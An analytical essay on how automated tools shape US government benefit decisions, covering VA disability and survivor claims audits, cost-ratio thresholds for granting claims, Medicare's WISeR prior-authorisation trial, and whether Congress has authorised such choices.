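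In Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, gives the example of a Navy veteran's claim. The software checks whether the veteran's ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain coasts and whether the dates fit, then shows the rater which requirements the evidence satisfies. Another tool fills in the memos VA needs when it considers a veteran's exposure to toxic substances, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*.

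There is good reason to automate this part of the work. Paul Shute, a former director of VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and making sense of evidence and then giving the veteran a decision took about 86 per cent of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision itself was one of the quickest parts. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that VA's Robert Orifici promised lawmakers in July 2026 that people would make that decision on disability claims. VA decides some survivors' claims automatically, however.

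VA has considered giving software a larger part. Its 2025 inventory of AI projects included Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would have proposed a rating for the rater to approve, but VA told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely. Thomas notes that VA's September 2025 AI strategy still lists "preliminary adjudication" among the tasks that generative AI could help automate.

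### The 2023 review of hypertension claims

The closest examination of VA's summary sheets, *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), is now old. In it, VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined the results of a trial that began in December 2021. The trial covered claims from veterans who already received compensation for hypertension (high blood pressure) and wanted a higher rating. Hypertension seemed an easy place to start because the rating depends on numbers. The software collected blood pressure readings and the names of medicines, at first from VA's treatment records and later from the claims folder too.

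The inspectors drew 30 claims at random from the 97 that VA completed between December 2021 and May 2022, and another 30 from the 86 it completed between June and September. Eleven summary sheets (37 per cent) were deficient in the first sample and 17 (57 per cent) in the second. With so few claims, the rise could be partly chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

One sheet dated a blood pressure reading to 1 January 1902, about 57 years before the veteran's birth, and listed several oxygen levels as blood pressure. Others left out readings or medicines, or did not show that a high reading came from an emergency room. VA's software could not search one important system, which holds records from the Department of Defense and from private doctors who treat veterans.

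Raters also reached the wrong decision in 16 of the 60 claims, or 27 per cent. The inspectors blamed these decisions mainly on guidance from VA's automation office to raters that differed from VA's manual on how to identify a veteran's usual blood pressure and when to order a medical examination. The 27 per cent is therefore not the software's error rate. Each batch had eight wrong decisions, although the second had six more deficient sheets. The inspectors did not review a matching set of claims that VA had handled in the old way, so the 27 per cent cannot show whether automation made decisions worse.

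In one of the wrong decisions, though, the inspectors could trace how an omission probably affected the result. A VA medical centre had taken three blood pressure readings from a veteran on the same day. The summary sheet listed two, one of which was high enough to support a higher rating. The third, which was too low, appeared only in the treatment records. VA's rule requires the rater to use the predominant reading, the most common or prevailing one. The high reading was one of the two on the sheet, but a minority of all three. The rater apparently used only the sheet and granted the increase.

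VA's own reviewers had missed the problem, reporting 100 per cent accuracy for sheets that the inspectors found deficient. A contractor hired by VA later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined. VA had checked the quality of only three of the 183 decisions. It has since changed the system, and according to The War Horse the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. The 2023 percentages therefore apply to an early version of the tool, used on one condition, and don't estimate how often the current version fails.

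### Faster claims and disputed error rates

Devlin told a House committee in April 2026 that the average VA claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, and that accuracy was over 94 per cent at the end of March, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that this was the accuracy for individual issues, and that VA's figure for whole claims was 83.31 per cent, as Government Executive reported.

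The two figures are compatible. A veteran may claim for a bad knee, hearing loss and hypertension together. If VA gets each issue right 94 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, it gets all three right in 83 per cent of such claims (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). Another VA official defended counting by issue because it shows where the mistakes are, whereas counting by claim marks the whole claim wrong for a single mistake. That is reasonable for managers, but a veteran is more likely to want to know whether his decision contains any mistake, and on VA's figures about one claim in six does. VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year, according to *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026). If the rate holds for all of them, about 250,000 contain an error, though some of those errors are minor.

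Critics doubt that things are improving. Jason Anderson, a former rater, told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support sped up his work but was "really hit or miss", so he often had to find what it had missed. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, said decisions came faster but contained many mistakes, and that VA letters told clients they had used the wrong form when they had not. According to FedScoop, Representative Nikki Budzinski told the July hearing that examiners felt like unpaid software testers.

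Hogan's November investigation with the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism reported a sharp rise in errors. VA's accuracy figures above come from the spring, so a later rise would not contradict them. Employees' complaints are good evidence that the tool makes mistakes and of what those mistakes look like, but weaker evidence of how often they happen, because raters remember the claims they had to correct better than the ones that went smoothly.

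Some of the reported errors may have nothing to do with the tool. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54. VA's refusal letter mentioned medical problems he did not have and cited a doctor's finding on a question that, by his account, the doctor had never evaluated. Rushing suspected that someone had pasted in text from another veteran's letter, a mistake a tired employee could make without AI.

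Too much changed at VA at once to judge the effect of automation from its overall accuracy rate. The rate was close to 97 per cent until spring 2022, fell to 90 per cent by the end of the Biden administration and then recovered to 94 per cent. As accuracy fell, VA was introducing automation, but it was also handling new PACT Act claims and training thousands of new employees. As accuracy recovered, VA was extending the tool, but those employees also had more experience by then.

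The faster processing is just as hard to explain. VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and in 2025 it raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month, but Budzinski said it had lost 2,700 examiners since January 2025. Automation probably helped, because much of the delay comes from gathering evidence. Even so, 80 per cent of VA's 600,000 pending claims were still at the evidence-gathering stage in July 2026.

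VA has been wrong about time savings before. In 2020 it was using a different tool, built on software that sorts claims into categories, and expected it to save three to five days per decision. In Santiago, an employee alleges that he analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks. VA withdrew the tool in July 2021, concluding that it probably did not reduce waiting times, and dismissed the employee the same month. In September 2026 a federal appeals court revived his whistleblower case, ruling that his allegations were detailed enough to proceed without deciding whether they were true.

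VA started the hypertension trial of Automated Decision Support's early version in one office, Boise, and had extended it to four by August 2022 and eight by December. A better test would have compared the change in errors on hypertension claims in those offices with the change in offices that did not yet have the tool. If errors had risen by three percentage points in the first group and two in the second, the tool might account for one point of the rise. VA could still run this test whenever it adds a condition, by introducing the tool in some offices a few months before the rest. It would have to check enough claims in each group and have reviewers search the original records instead of relying on the summary sheet.

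### How a missing record changes a decision

A rater could catch the wrong date on the 1902 blood pressure reading just by reading the summary sheet. But a sheet can look complete when a reading is missing, so to catch the missing third reading, she had to open the treatment records and notice that the sheet had left it out.

In the hypertension trial, each sheet carried a warning that the system did not check every source and that raters had to review the rest themselves. Raters told VA OIG inspectors that there was still a risk of someone deciding from the sheet alone. In 2026 Devlin presented the saving in reading time as a benefit of automation, telling Congress that employees had the information in front of them "without having to look through thousands of pages of medical records", according to MeriTalk. Raters can save that much time only if they don't check everything themselves,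 which means relying on the software to have found what matters.

Better software may not solve this if raters check it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old tool leaves a decisive record off the sheet in 10 per cent of claims. Raters distrust the tool and find the missing record themselves four times out of five, so they decide 2 per cent of claims without it. A new tool leaves the record off in only 5 per cent of claims, but raters trust it and find the missing record only one time in five, so they decide 4 per cent of claims without it. The share of claims decided without the record is *m*(1 − *c*), where *m* is how often the tool misses the record and *c* is how often the rater then finds it. The new tool halves *m*, but the share still doubles because automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, lowers *c* from 0.8 to 0.2.

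The same thing could happen to the warehouse worker. Suppose his surgeon's report, which limits him to lifting five kilograms, arrives as a blurred fax that a search tool fails to read, so the examiner sees only a scan, some physiotherapy notes and the worker's own statement that he cannot lift. Without the surgeon's limit, she decides that he is exaggerating and can still handle boxes. At step four she finds that he can return to the warehouse, and refuses the claim. The denial is wrongful because the software could not read the fax, even though she read everything in front of her, applied the test correctly and signed the decision herself.

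A general warning to check other sources does not help her much, because it appears on every file. A more useful warning would list what the software searched and what it could not read, for example "St Mary's Hospital, 14 pages received by fax, text not recognised". She could then open those 14 pages first.

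## How targets and thresholds write an agency's values into the system

Suppose the examiner opens the 14 faxed pages and finds the surgeon's report. With that report in the file, a statistical model gives the warehouse worker a 30 per cent chance of meeting the legal test. Whether that is enough to pay him depends on the threshold the agency has set for granting a claim. The agency's choice of threshold depends on how bad it considers wrongly paying a claim compared with wrongly refusing one.

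### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a claimant qualifies, *G* the cost of a wrongful grant and *D* the cost of a wrongful denial. Granting the claim is a mistake only if he does not qualify, so the expected cost of granting is (1 − *p*)*G*. Refusing it is a mistake only if he does, so the expected cost of refusing is *pD*. Granting costs less when

(1 − *p*)*G* < *pD*

Adding *pG* to both sides gives *G* < *p*(*G* + *D*), so the agency should grant when

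*p* > *G* / (*G* + *D*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *D* to *G*. If the agency considers the mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and it refuses the warehouse worker. If it considers a wrongful denial three times as bad, so that *D* = 3*G*, the threshold is *G*/(4*G*), or 0.25, and it pays him. An official might defend the second ratio by pointing out that a disabled man can lose his home while he waits for a hearing, whereas the agency can stop a mistaken payment when it discovers the error.

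For a pilot's licence, by contrast, a wrongful grant is worse than a wrongful denial. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.999, and the FAA should license an applicant only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure she is safe. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, about 1 in 112 of those the model flagged would have had a serious accident. Refusing them all makes sense only if such an accident is more than 111 times as bad as grounding a safe pilot. Many people would accept that ratio for an airline captain with 180 passengers, but fewer would for someone who flies alone over farmland, so the FAA might reasonably use the same model with different thresholds for the two licences.

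### Fewer errors or less harm

A larger example, again with invented numbers, shows how the choice affects a whole caseload. An agency has 10,000 claims, and the model scores 2,500 of them at each of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The scores are accurate, so 250 of the claimants scored at 0.1 qualify, as do 750 of those at 0.3, 1,750 at 0.7 and 2,250 at 0.9.

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
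| Claims granted | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Wrongful grants | 1,000 | 2,750 |
| Wrongful denials | 1,000 | 250 |
| All errors | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Total cost if *D* = *G* | 2,000*G* | 3,000*G* |
| Total cost if *D* = 3*G* | 4,000*G* | 3,500*G* |

The threshold of 0.5 results in a third fewer errors than the threshold of 0.25, but the lower threshold causes less harm if a wrongful denial is three times as bad as a wrongful grant.

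The two thresholds differ only in how they treat the 2,500 people who scored 0.3. Paying them adds 1,750 wrongful grants and avoids 750 wrongful denials, which is worthwhile if *D* is more than two and a third times *G*. A statistician could make the scores more accurate, find out how many refused claimants lose their homes and add up what wrongful grants cost the Treasury, but she could not work out from data how much public money it is worth spending to spare one disabled person a refusal. An agency that picks 0.5 because it produces the fewest errors has still made a value judgement, namely that the two mistakes are equally bad.

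Sometimes the law sets the threshold. If claimants must show that they are more likely than not to qualify, the threshold is 0.5, and an agency that used 0.25 or 0.7 would be changing the legal standard.

The ratio can also be hard to find in a finished system. Coglianese and Lehr note that many learning algorithms let an agency set a "cost ratio", its preferred ratio of false positives to false negatives, and that an agency could use this setting to bias results deliberately. Suppose the developers count every wrongful denial as three mistakes when they train the model. The model then produces higher scores, and the agency pays the same people with a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores as it would with a threshold of 0.25 on the old ones. An auditor who saw only the 0.5 threshold would conclude that the agency considered the two mistakes equally bad.

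### Choosing what the model predicts

The derivation treats *p* as the probability that a claimant meets the legal test. No database records who truly met it, so developers train the model on a target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the test. For a disability claim, the target could be past awards, appeal results or cost.

If the target is past awards, a score of 0.3 means that officials granted 30 per cent of similar claims. Perhaps those officials were too suspicious of back pain, and half of these claimants qualified. An agency that had thought carefully about *G* and *D* and set its threshold at 0.4 would then refuse people whose true probability of qualifying was 0.5, because the officials' suspicion had lowered their scores.

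Although a judge has examined the decision again, appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone challenged. Coglianese and Lehr point out that some wrongly refused people never appeal, for reasons unrelated to the merits of their claims. Even the 3.3 per cent reversal rate that the Supreme Court considered in a 1976 disability case left out people who got a refusal changed by sending in new evidence. Imagine that an agency refuses 1,000 city claimants and 1,000 rural ones, and that 200 refusals in each group are wrong. The city claimants have lawyers nearby and overturn 160 of theirs, while the rural claimants overturn 40. A model trained to predict reversals would predict that refusals of rural claimants are a quarter as likely to be overturned, and an agency that relied on it to avoid reversals would refuse more rural claimants.

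Cost is the easiest of the three to measure and the furthest from the legal test. A disabled man of 30 may draw benefits for decades longer than a man of 63 with the same injury. A model that predicted total payments would therefore rate the younger man's claim as riskier to grant, although how long he might draw benefits has no bearing on whether he can work.

The way a system handles evidence can have the same effect as a choice of target. *Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey, 2016) summarises an account by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, of an automated system that VA had introduced to speed up disability ratings. By his account, the system could not tell when veterans were exaggerating, and it consistently awarded more than human raters had. Taking veterans at their word produces more wrongful grants and fewer wrongful denials, much as a lower threshold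 would. The human raters may have doubted too many honest veterans, so the higher awards do not prove that the system was wrong.

### Options that a screen leaves out

A program can favour one result even if it produces no score. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion article by a data scientist, uses as its main example the SSA's eCAT, the set of screens in which examiners record their analysis. Examiners must use eCAT for initial disability decisions. It takes them through the five steps in a fixed order, offers certain options at each, and turns their answers into a standard explanation that judges later read. If the screens have no place for a line of reasoning that the law allows, the explanation will not contain it, and a judge could not tell whether the examiner had rejected that reasoning or had never been offered it.

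Talbert's evidence is that version 9.0 of the SSA's eCAT software stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using Rule 204.00 of the disability grid to decide a claim. The agency did this without amending the regulation. The example is weaker than the general argument because Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy work and normally leads to a refusal, so blocking it may have protected claimants. The word "inadvertently" also suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake, not removing a lawful option. Still, the change applied to every examiner at once, and the same method could remove an option that claimants need.

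Talbert considers another case stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people it may deport, uses a program that recommends whether to hold or release each person. ICE removed "release" from the possible recommendations, in effect setting the threshold for recommending release above 1, where no one could reach it. One study estimated that this cut releases by half. Releases did not fall to zero, which suggests that officers could still release people against the program's advice.

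### Paying a contractor for refusals

An agency can influence a system's results without changing the software, through how it pays the company that runs it. The US government is testing such an arrangement in Medicare, its health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. In traditional Medicare, doctors could usually treat a patient first and bill afterwards. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can request approval in advance (prior authorisation) or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. Either way, a private company using AI does the review, and the contractor that processes Medicare's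 payments must follow the company's decision.

The company earns money when it refuses a request. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refusal starts from the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in that region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. EFF, a digital-rights group that is suing CMS for records of the trial, says companies can receive up to 20 per cent of the savings. By contrast, Medicare reimburses its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews.

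The threshold formula shows why critics worry. Suppose an injection costs $1,000 and the company would receive $200 for a refusal that stands. The patient has a 90 per cent chance of meeting Medicare's rules, but doctors get only one in five wrongful refusals reversed. A refusal therefore has an 18 per cent chance of being reversed (0.9 × 0.2), so refusing earns the company $164 on average, while approving earns it nothing. If it considered only its pay, it would refuse every patient, however likely they were to qualify. To make it approve patients who are more likely than not to qualify, CMS would have to penalise it by an average of $360 for each wrongful refusal, nearly twice the fee.

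CMS has tried to build in such penalties. A licensed clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the company pays for each new review. It receives at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, and none if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's pay or end its contract. These rules should discourage a company from refusing patients whose doctors will contest the decision. They protect patients less when the doctor gives up, because the company keeps its fee unless an audit finds the mistake.

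CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) justifies WISeR by arguing that paying doctors for each treatment separately, as traditional Medicare does, often leads to unnecessary treatment. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which cover chronic wounds, rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years, and the health department's inspector general warned of fraud. The companies that review treatments under WISeR earn more by refusing them, whereas doctors earn more by providing them, and neither payment depends directly on whether the patient needs the treatment.

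The trial has reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a study that Neprash and Barnett published in *JAMA* in October. Over the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 7 per cent in the six states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere. Other treatments covered by the trial fell by 22 per cent in those states and 4 per cent elsewhere. Use did not change significantly for treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did, which is good evidence that the reviews caused the drop. However, the effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the treatments that patients missed would have been wasteful, so nobody can say how many of the refusals were wrongful.

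An approval rate does not show whether denials were correct. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the company reviewing requests in Texas approved about 62 per cent at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review, so more than half of the requests that failed at first later succeeded. Doctors may have left out documents the first time, or the first review may have been too strict. Terzo's *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (2026) reports that a lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait, but a count of denials does not show how many were wrong.

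KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes an Oklahoma radiologist who recorded four times that a patient had no numbness. The company working in Oklahoma still refused the operation because of numbness. An Arizona doctor asked for an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspected that AI had invented or garbled the facts, though a careless person could have made either mistake. The head of the Oklahoma company said he had heard of no such errors.

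Delays affected patients who qualified as well as those who did not. According to Senator Cantwell's office, approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals used to take one to three days but took 15 to 20 under WISeR. Letters obtained by EFF show that CMS had noticed some of the problems early. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the agency challenged four of the six companies between January and March. It told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days. It told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start, and the letters do not establish that anyone lost treatment they needed. An earlier batch of records includes reports of harm to patients, according to Cohen's (2026) article for EFF,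 *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

The WISeR fee changes how much the company applying Medicare's coverage rules gains from a refusal, and companies can respond by deciding doubtful cases against the patient. This can happen even if WISeR leaves the written rules unchanged, as CMS says it does.

### Whether Congress has authorised the choice

Whoever sets a cost ratio, a target, a list of options or a contractor's fee is making policy, and in the United States an agency's power to make policy has to come from Congress. The Constitution gives Congress all legislative power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may pass some of that power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have seldom enforced this strictly. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in the 1930s, and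 it has accepted instructions as loose as acting in the "public interest".

Coglianese and Lehr argue that software easily passes this test. A learning algorithm needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. If "the public interest" is a clear enough guide, so is a goal written as an equation. They also consider the objection that handing power to a machine is worse than handing it to a private company, which the Supreme Court once called delegation "in its most obnoxious form". They reply that software has no interests of its own, and that officials choose its goal and can change that goal or switch the software off.

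Their other reply compares software to a measuring instrument. The Federal Communications Commission once relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure radio audiences for its rules on who could own stations. A court allowed this because the commission still decided what served the public interest. Similarly, food-safety officials who use a thermometer to work out how cold to keep fish do not give it any authority. Most of this discussion concerns software that writes general rules, but the reasoning would extend to software that decides claims.

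The argument is persuasive as a prediction about the constitutional question, but it gives less reason to think that an agency has chosen the right goal. "Minimise disability payments" is far more precise than "the public interest", but it would contradict the law that created the benefit. Coglianese and Lehr begin with a case in which Congress knowingly authorises the software and helps to define its goal. They concede that an agency is more likely to adopt software under an older law that does not mention it. The agency's staff or a vendor would then write the goal, and its precision would not be evidence that Congress had agreed to it.

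The comparison with a thermometer also leaves out a human decision. A thermometer shows that the fish is at four degrees, but a person has to decide that four degrees is cold enough. The disability model's score of 0.3 is like the reading, and the threshold of 0.25 is like the limit. The score is also less neutral than a temperature because it depends on the target the model is trained to predict. Two working thermometers in the same box of fish will agree, but a model trained on past awards and one trained on appeals could give the warehouse worker very different scores without either being faulty.

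The companies that configure and run the software in WISeR have interests to serve, even though the software has none. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded in May that the notice launching the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to companies that CMS pays from the savings. GAO found that CMS should have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect, but was not deciding whether the transfer was constitutional. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the trial. Members of Congress therefore debated the arrangement only after companies had been refusing requests for months.

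Cuéllar's worries about what he calls "cyberdelegation" are about what happens after an agency adopts a system. He thinks it will be hard to specify an agency's goals properly. He also expects officials to stop overruling the software, even when they have information suggesting it is wrong, and organised groups to defend whatever pattern of decisions it has produced. If he is right, the power to switch the system off is a weaker safeguard than Coglianese and Lehr suppose. According to Bailey, raters at VA in 2014 overrode the automated rating in less than 2 per cent of 1.4 million decisions. This may be because the software was usually right, but VA also referred every override to a supervisor, which gave raters a reason to avoid them.

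Cuéllar also fears that public debate will suffer because few people will understand how a complex system reached a decision. That is a serious problem for the inner workings of a learned model, but an agency can state the target and the cost ratio in two sentences.

Part of Coglianese and Lehr's case has since lost its legal basis. When they wrote in 2017, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a practice called Chevron deference. They found it hard to see how a court could reject an agency's decision to use machine learning under that standard, though they warned that the standard might change. The Supreme Court abolished it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. An agency that reads "disabled" as "scores at least 0.6" would have to persuade a judge that this is the best reading, not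 just a reasonable one. The constitutional argument is unaffected because it does not depend on Chevron. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and the Social Security Act lets the SSA make rules about the proof that claimants must provide.

The legal scholars David Barron and Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, proposed that courts defer less to readings of the law by junior staff than to those for which an agency's leaders take responsibility. Coglianese and Lehr suggest in a footnote that, by the same reasoning, a court might look harder at a system if only junior staff had chosen its goal. The proposal depended on Chevron, but the reason for it still applies, because a developer who accepts a default setting of 0.5 may not know that she has decided how the government weighs a disabled person's hardship against public money.

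### The values that officials already apply

Supporters of automation can reply that human officials also make value judgements, and that nobody can see those judgements. Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 claims, an official pays claimants who score 0.9 and refuses those who score 0.7. She is behaving as if a wrongful grant were between 2⅓ and 9 times as bad as a wrongful denial. A colleague who pays claimants who score 0.3 or more but refuses those who score 0.1 is behaving as if the reverse were true. Neither has written down a ratio, and probably neither has thought of one, so an auditor could estimate their ratios only by comparing hundreds of their decisions.

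Bailey adds that officials have their own interests, such as protecting their budgets and pleasing the members of Congress who oversee them. Outside attempts to correct them have a poor record. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Social Security disability as the standard example of a programme that repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to improve. Management inside the agency often did better. A single threshold would at least remove differences in how officials decide.

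This is a strong argument that the present system is not neutral, but a weaker one that software makes values easier to see. Officials have to explain their decisions, and a claimant can read the explanation and dispute it, while only people with access to a vendor's settings can see the threshold. Differences between officials are unfair, but they also mean that a claimant refused by one official may persuade another on appeal, whereas a badly chosen threshold applies to every claimant at once.

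### Putting the settings out for public comment

An agency can make these choices public through rulemaking. It would publish the proposed target and cost ratio, invite comments and respond to them before adopting a final version. Coglianese and Lehr suggest using rulemaking to examine an automated system and settle its parameters before anyone's claim depends on it.

It is unclear whether the law already requires this. US agencies must usually invite comments on rules that bind people, but not on guidance or their internal procedures. Haim finds no settled answer to how an algorithm that adjudicators have to follow fits into that scheme. Agencies have a practical reason to prefer the word "guidance", since they can change guidance quickly and need not publish it. The health department argued that the WISeR notice was guidance and so did not have to go to Congress. GAO replied that the law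 on reporting rules to Congress applies to guidance too. That law covers many documents that need no public comment, so GAO's decision does not settle when an agency must invite comments on its software.

Talbert proposes requiring comment on major changes to a system if officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, it limits the reasoning they may lawfully use, and its output becomes part of the record that a court reviews. He would exempt minor changes, including threshold adjustments that do not materially affect results. That exemption needs careful limits. In the earlier example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would alter only one number in the program but change the result for a quarter of all claimants.

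Rulemaking is slow, and an agency that had to invite comments every time it retrained a model might keep using an old one that made more mistakes. It could avoid this by setting the target, the cost ratio and the available options in the rule and leaving the technical work to staff. Staff would have to show that each new version of the model still applied the published ratio. Some agencies may also fear that publicity will help people cheat. That is a good reason not to disclose which details of an application trigger a fraud check, but it hardly applies to a cost ratio, because knowing that the threshold is 0.25 does not help an applicant fake a spinal injury.

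The notice could be short. The SSA might propose to count a wrongful denial as three times as bad as a wrongful grant, and so to pay any claimant whose chance of qualifying is above 25 per cent. Without needing to know how the model works, a patients' group could argue for a ratio of five, which would lower the threshold to about 17 per cent, and a taxpayers' group could argue for a ratio of one, which would raise it to 50 per cent.

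## Granting a claim with no person involved

If an agency's software can grant claims but not refuse them, the agency does not have to choose a threshold for refusing people. VA has used such software for years to pay Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a tax-free monthly benefit for the spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death was connected to military service. VA has promised that people will decide living veterans' disability claims, but each year thousands of survivors receive a grant that no employee has seen.

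### From death certificate to payment

Suppose VA has been compensating a veteran for heart disease caused by his service. He dies of it, and his widow sends VA an application and a death certificate. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes software that scans the documents, extracts data and applies fixed rules. For her claim to pass, the software would have to find, among other things, that the cause of death matches a condition VA had already linked to his service, and that she was married to him. If the claim passes every rule, the software produces the decision, authorises the payment and sends her a letter.

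If the claim fails a rule at any stage, it goes to VA's staff in Philadelphia, where one employee gathers the evidence and another decides the claim. VA does not let the same employee both enter and authorise an award. At least two people therefore handle every payment on these claims, whereas an automated grant has no such second check.

Fixed rules produce no score, but staff still have to decide how closely the evidence must match. A strict rule sends more survivors to the queue in Philadelphia, while a loose one pays more people who do not qualify. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a case in which the match was too loose. VA had linked a veteran's hypertension to his service, but he died of pulmonary hypertension, a different disease involving high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The software approved $22,692 for his family in two days.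 Only a doctor's opinion could have connected the two conditions. A rule that looked for the word "hypertension" would lead to the same error in every such case.

VA started with easier claims, which didn't require it to determine the cause of death. In 2014 it began automatically paying survivors of certain veterans it had rated as totally disabled. VA says that in November 2019 it extended the automation to claims involving deaths caused by service-connected conditions, though its staff told the inspectors this happened in May 2020. In May 2025 VA said improved automation was helping it process more than 1,000 payments or adjustments a day for this benefit.

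### What the inspectors found

The inspectors looked at automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024, about 8,100 after excluding cases outside the review's scope. They randomly selected 80 claims in which hypertension had caused or contributed to the death, because early tests had suggested more mistakes in these, and 80 from all other claims. Hypertension claims made up half of the sample but only about an eighth of the grants, so the inspectors weighted the results to correct for this. They also checked 20 grants from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

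| Problem | Claims in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,100 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| The decision lacked the long explanation that VA's manual then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| The letter did not state the findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| An internal summary sheet listed information in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
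| VA paid the wrong amount or the wrong person | 9 | At least 190 |

Nearly every decision or letter had at least one legal or procedural defect, but the evidence supported most of the grants. A widow could receive the right amount every month and still count among the 8,000 because her decision did not list her marriage certificate. North Carolina public radio therefore misread the results in its headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*.

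Only the last row of the table concerns money. The inspectors reported that at least 2 per cent of grants led to wrong payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Both figures are deliberately cautious, because nine cases are too few for a precise estimate. The inspectors' central estimate was 418 grants, or about 5 per cent, and $6.7 million. The upper end of their range was 713 grants, or about 9 per cent. The true rate of wrong payments is therefore probably higher than the 2 per cent in their summary, but far below 98 per cent.

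The $2.7 million includes underpayments, although the radio station WFDD also described the whole sum as overpayments. In some cases the software granted a claim without checking that the claimant was eligible, or without evidence tying the death to service. In others it set the wrong start date or failed to pay a surviving spouse the extra allowance for a caregiver.

Some of the defects, such as errors in the internal summary sheet, hardly matter to survivors. VA dropped the long explanation from its manual in March 2025, the month the inspectors shared their findings, and its staff said that employees in the field had often left it out too. The inspectors did not review claims that employees had decided, so the results don't show whether employees would have paid survivors more accurately.

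They also did not review refusals. Nieberg reports a concern that the software may also be rejecting valid claims. For this benefit, however, when the software cannot grant a claim, it passes the claim to an employee, so an employee would have made any wrongful denial.

### What the letters left out

Federal law requires VA to tell a claimant what evidence it considered and which findings were in her favour. Most of the automated decisions listed only the death certificate, even when the software had probably used other documents, such as proof of marriage. The letters described evidence in terms like "The application", with no form number or date of receipt. The section headed "Findings of Facts" usually referred the survivor to a general attachment about the legal criteria.

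The date on which VA received a widow's application can affect when her payments start. If the letter omits that date, she cannot easily check whether VA has paid her from the right month, and the inspectors did find wrong start dates. VA's findings also bind its later decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. A widow who has just received the right payment may not care about these details, but if an official questions her marriage five years later, she will want a document showing that VA has already accepted it.

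VA replied that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify whether they belong in the decision or the letter. This argument has some force because a grant implies that VA accepted the link between the death and military service. It is weaker for findings about the marriage or the veteran's qualifying service, which a general attachment cannot establish for a particular family. VA staff had agreed in 2025 that the letters did not give proper notice of favourable findings.

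### Why the defect lasted

In April 2020 a VA analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The office responsible closed the report the same month without changing anything. It reasoned that the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the death certificate, and that the two together would satisfy the law. More than three years later the inspectors found the same defect in every decision they sampled.

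VA's quality checks did not reveal the missing favourable findings because they tested results. The checklist for automated claims asked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and granted the right claims. A letter without favourable findings could pass because the software had followed its rules, which were incomplete. The checklist for employees' decisions also covered the evidence summary and how the employee had developed the claim.

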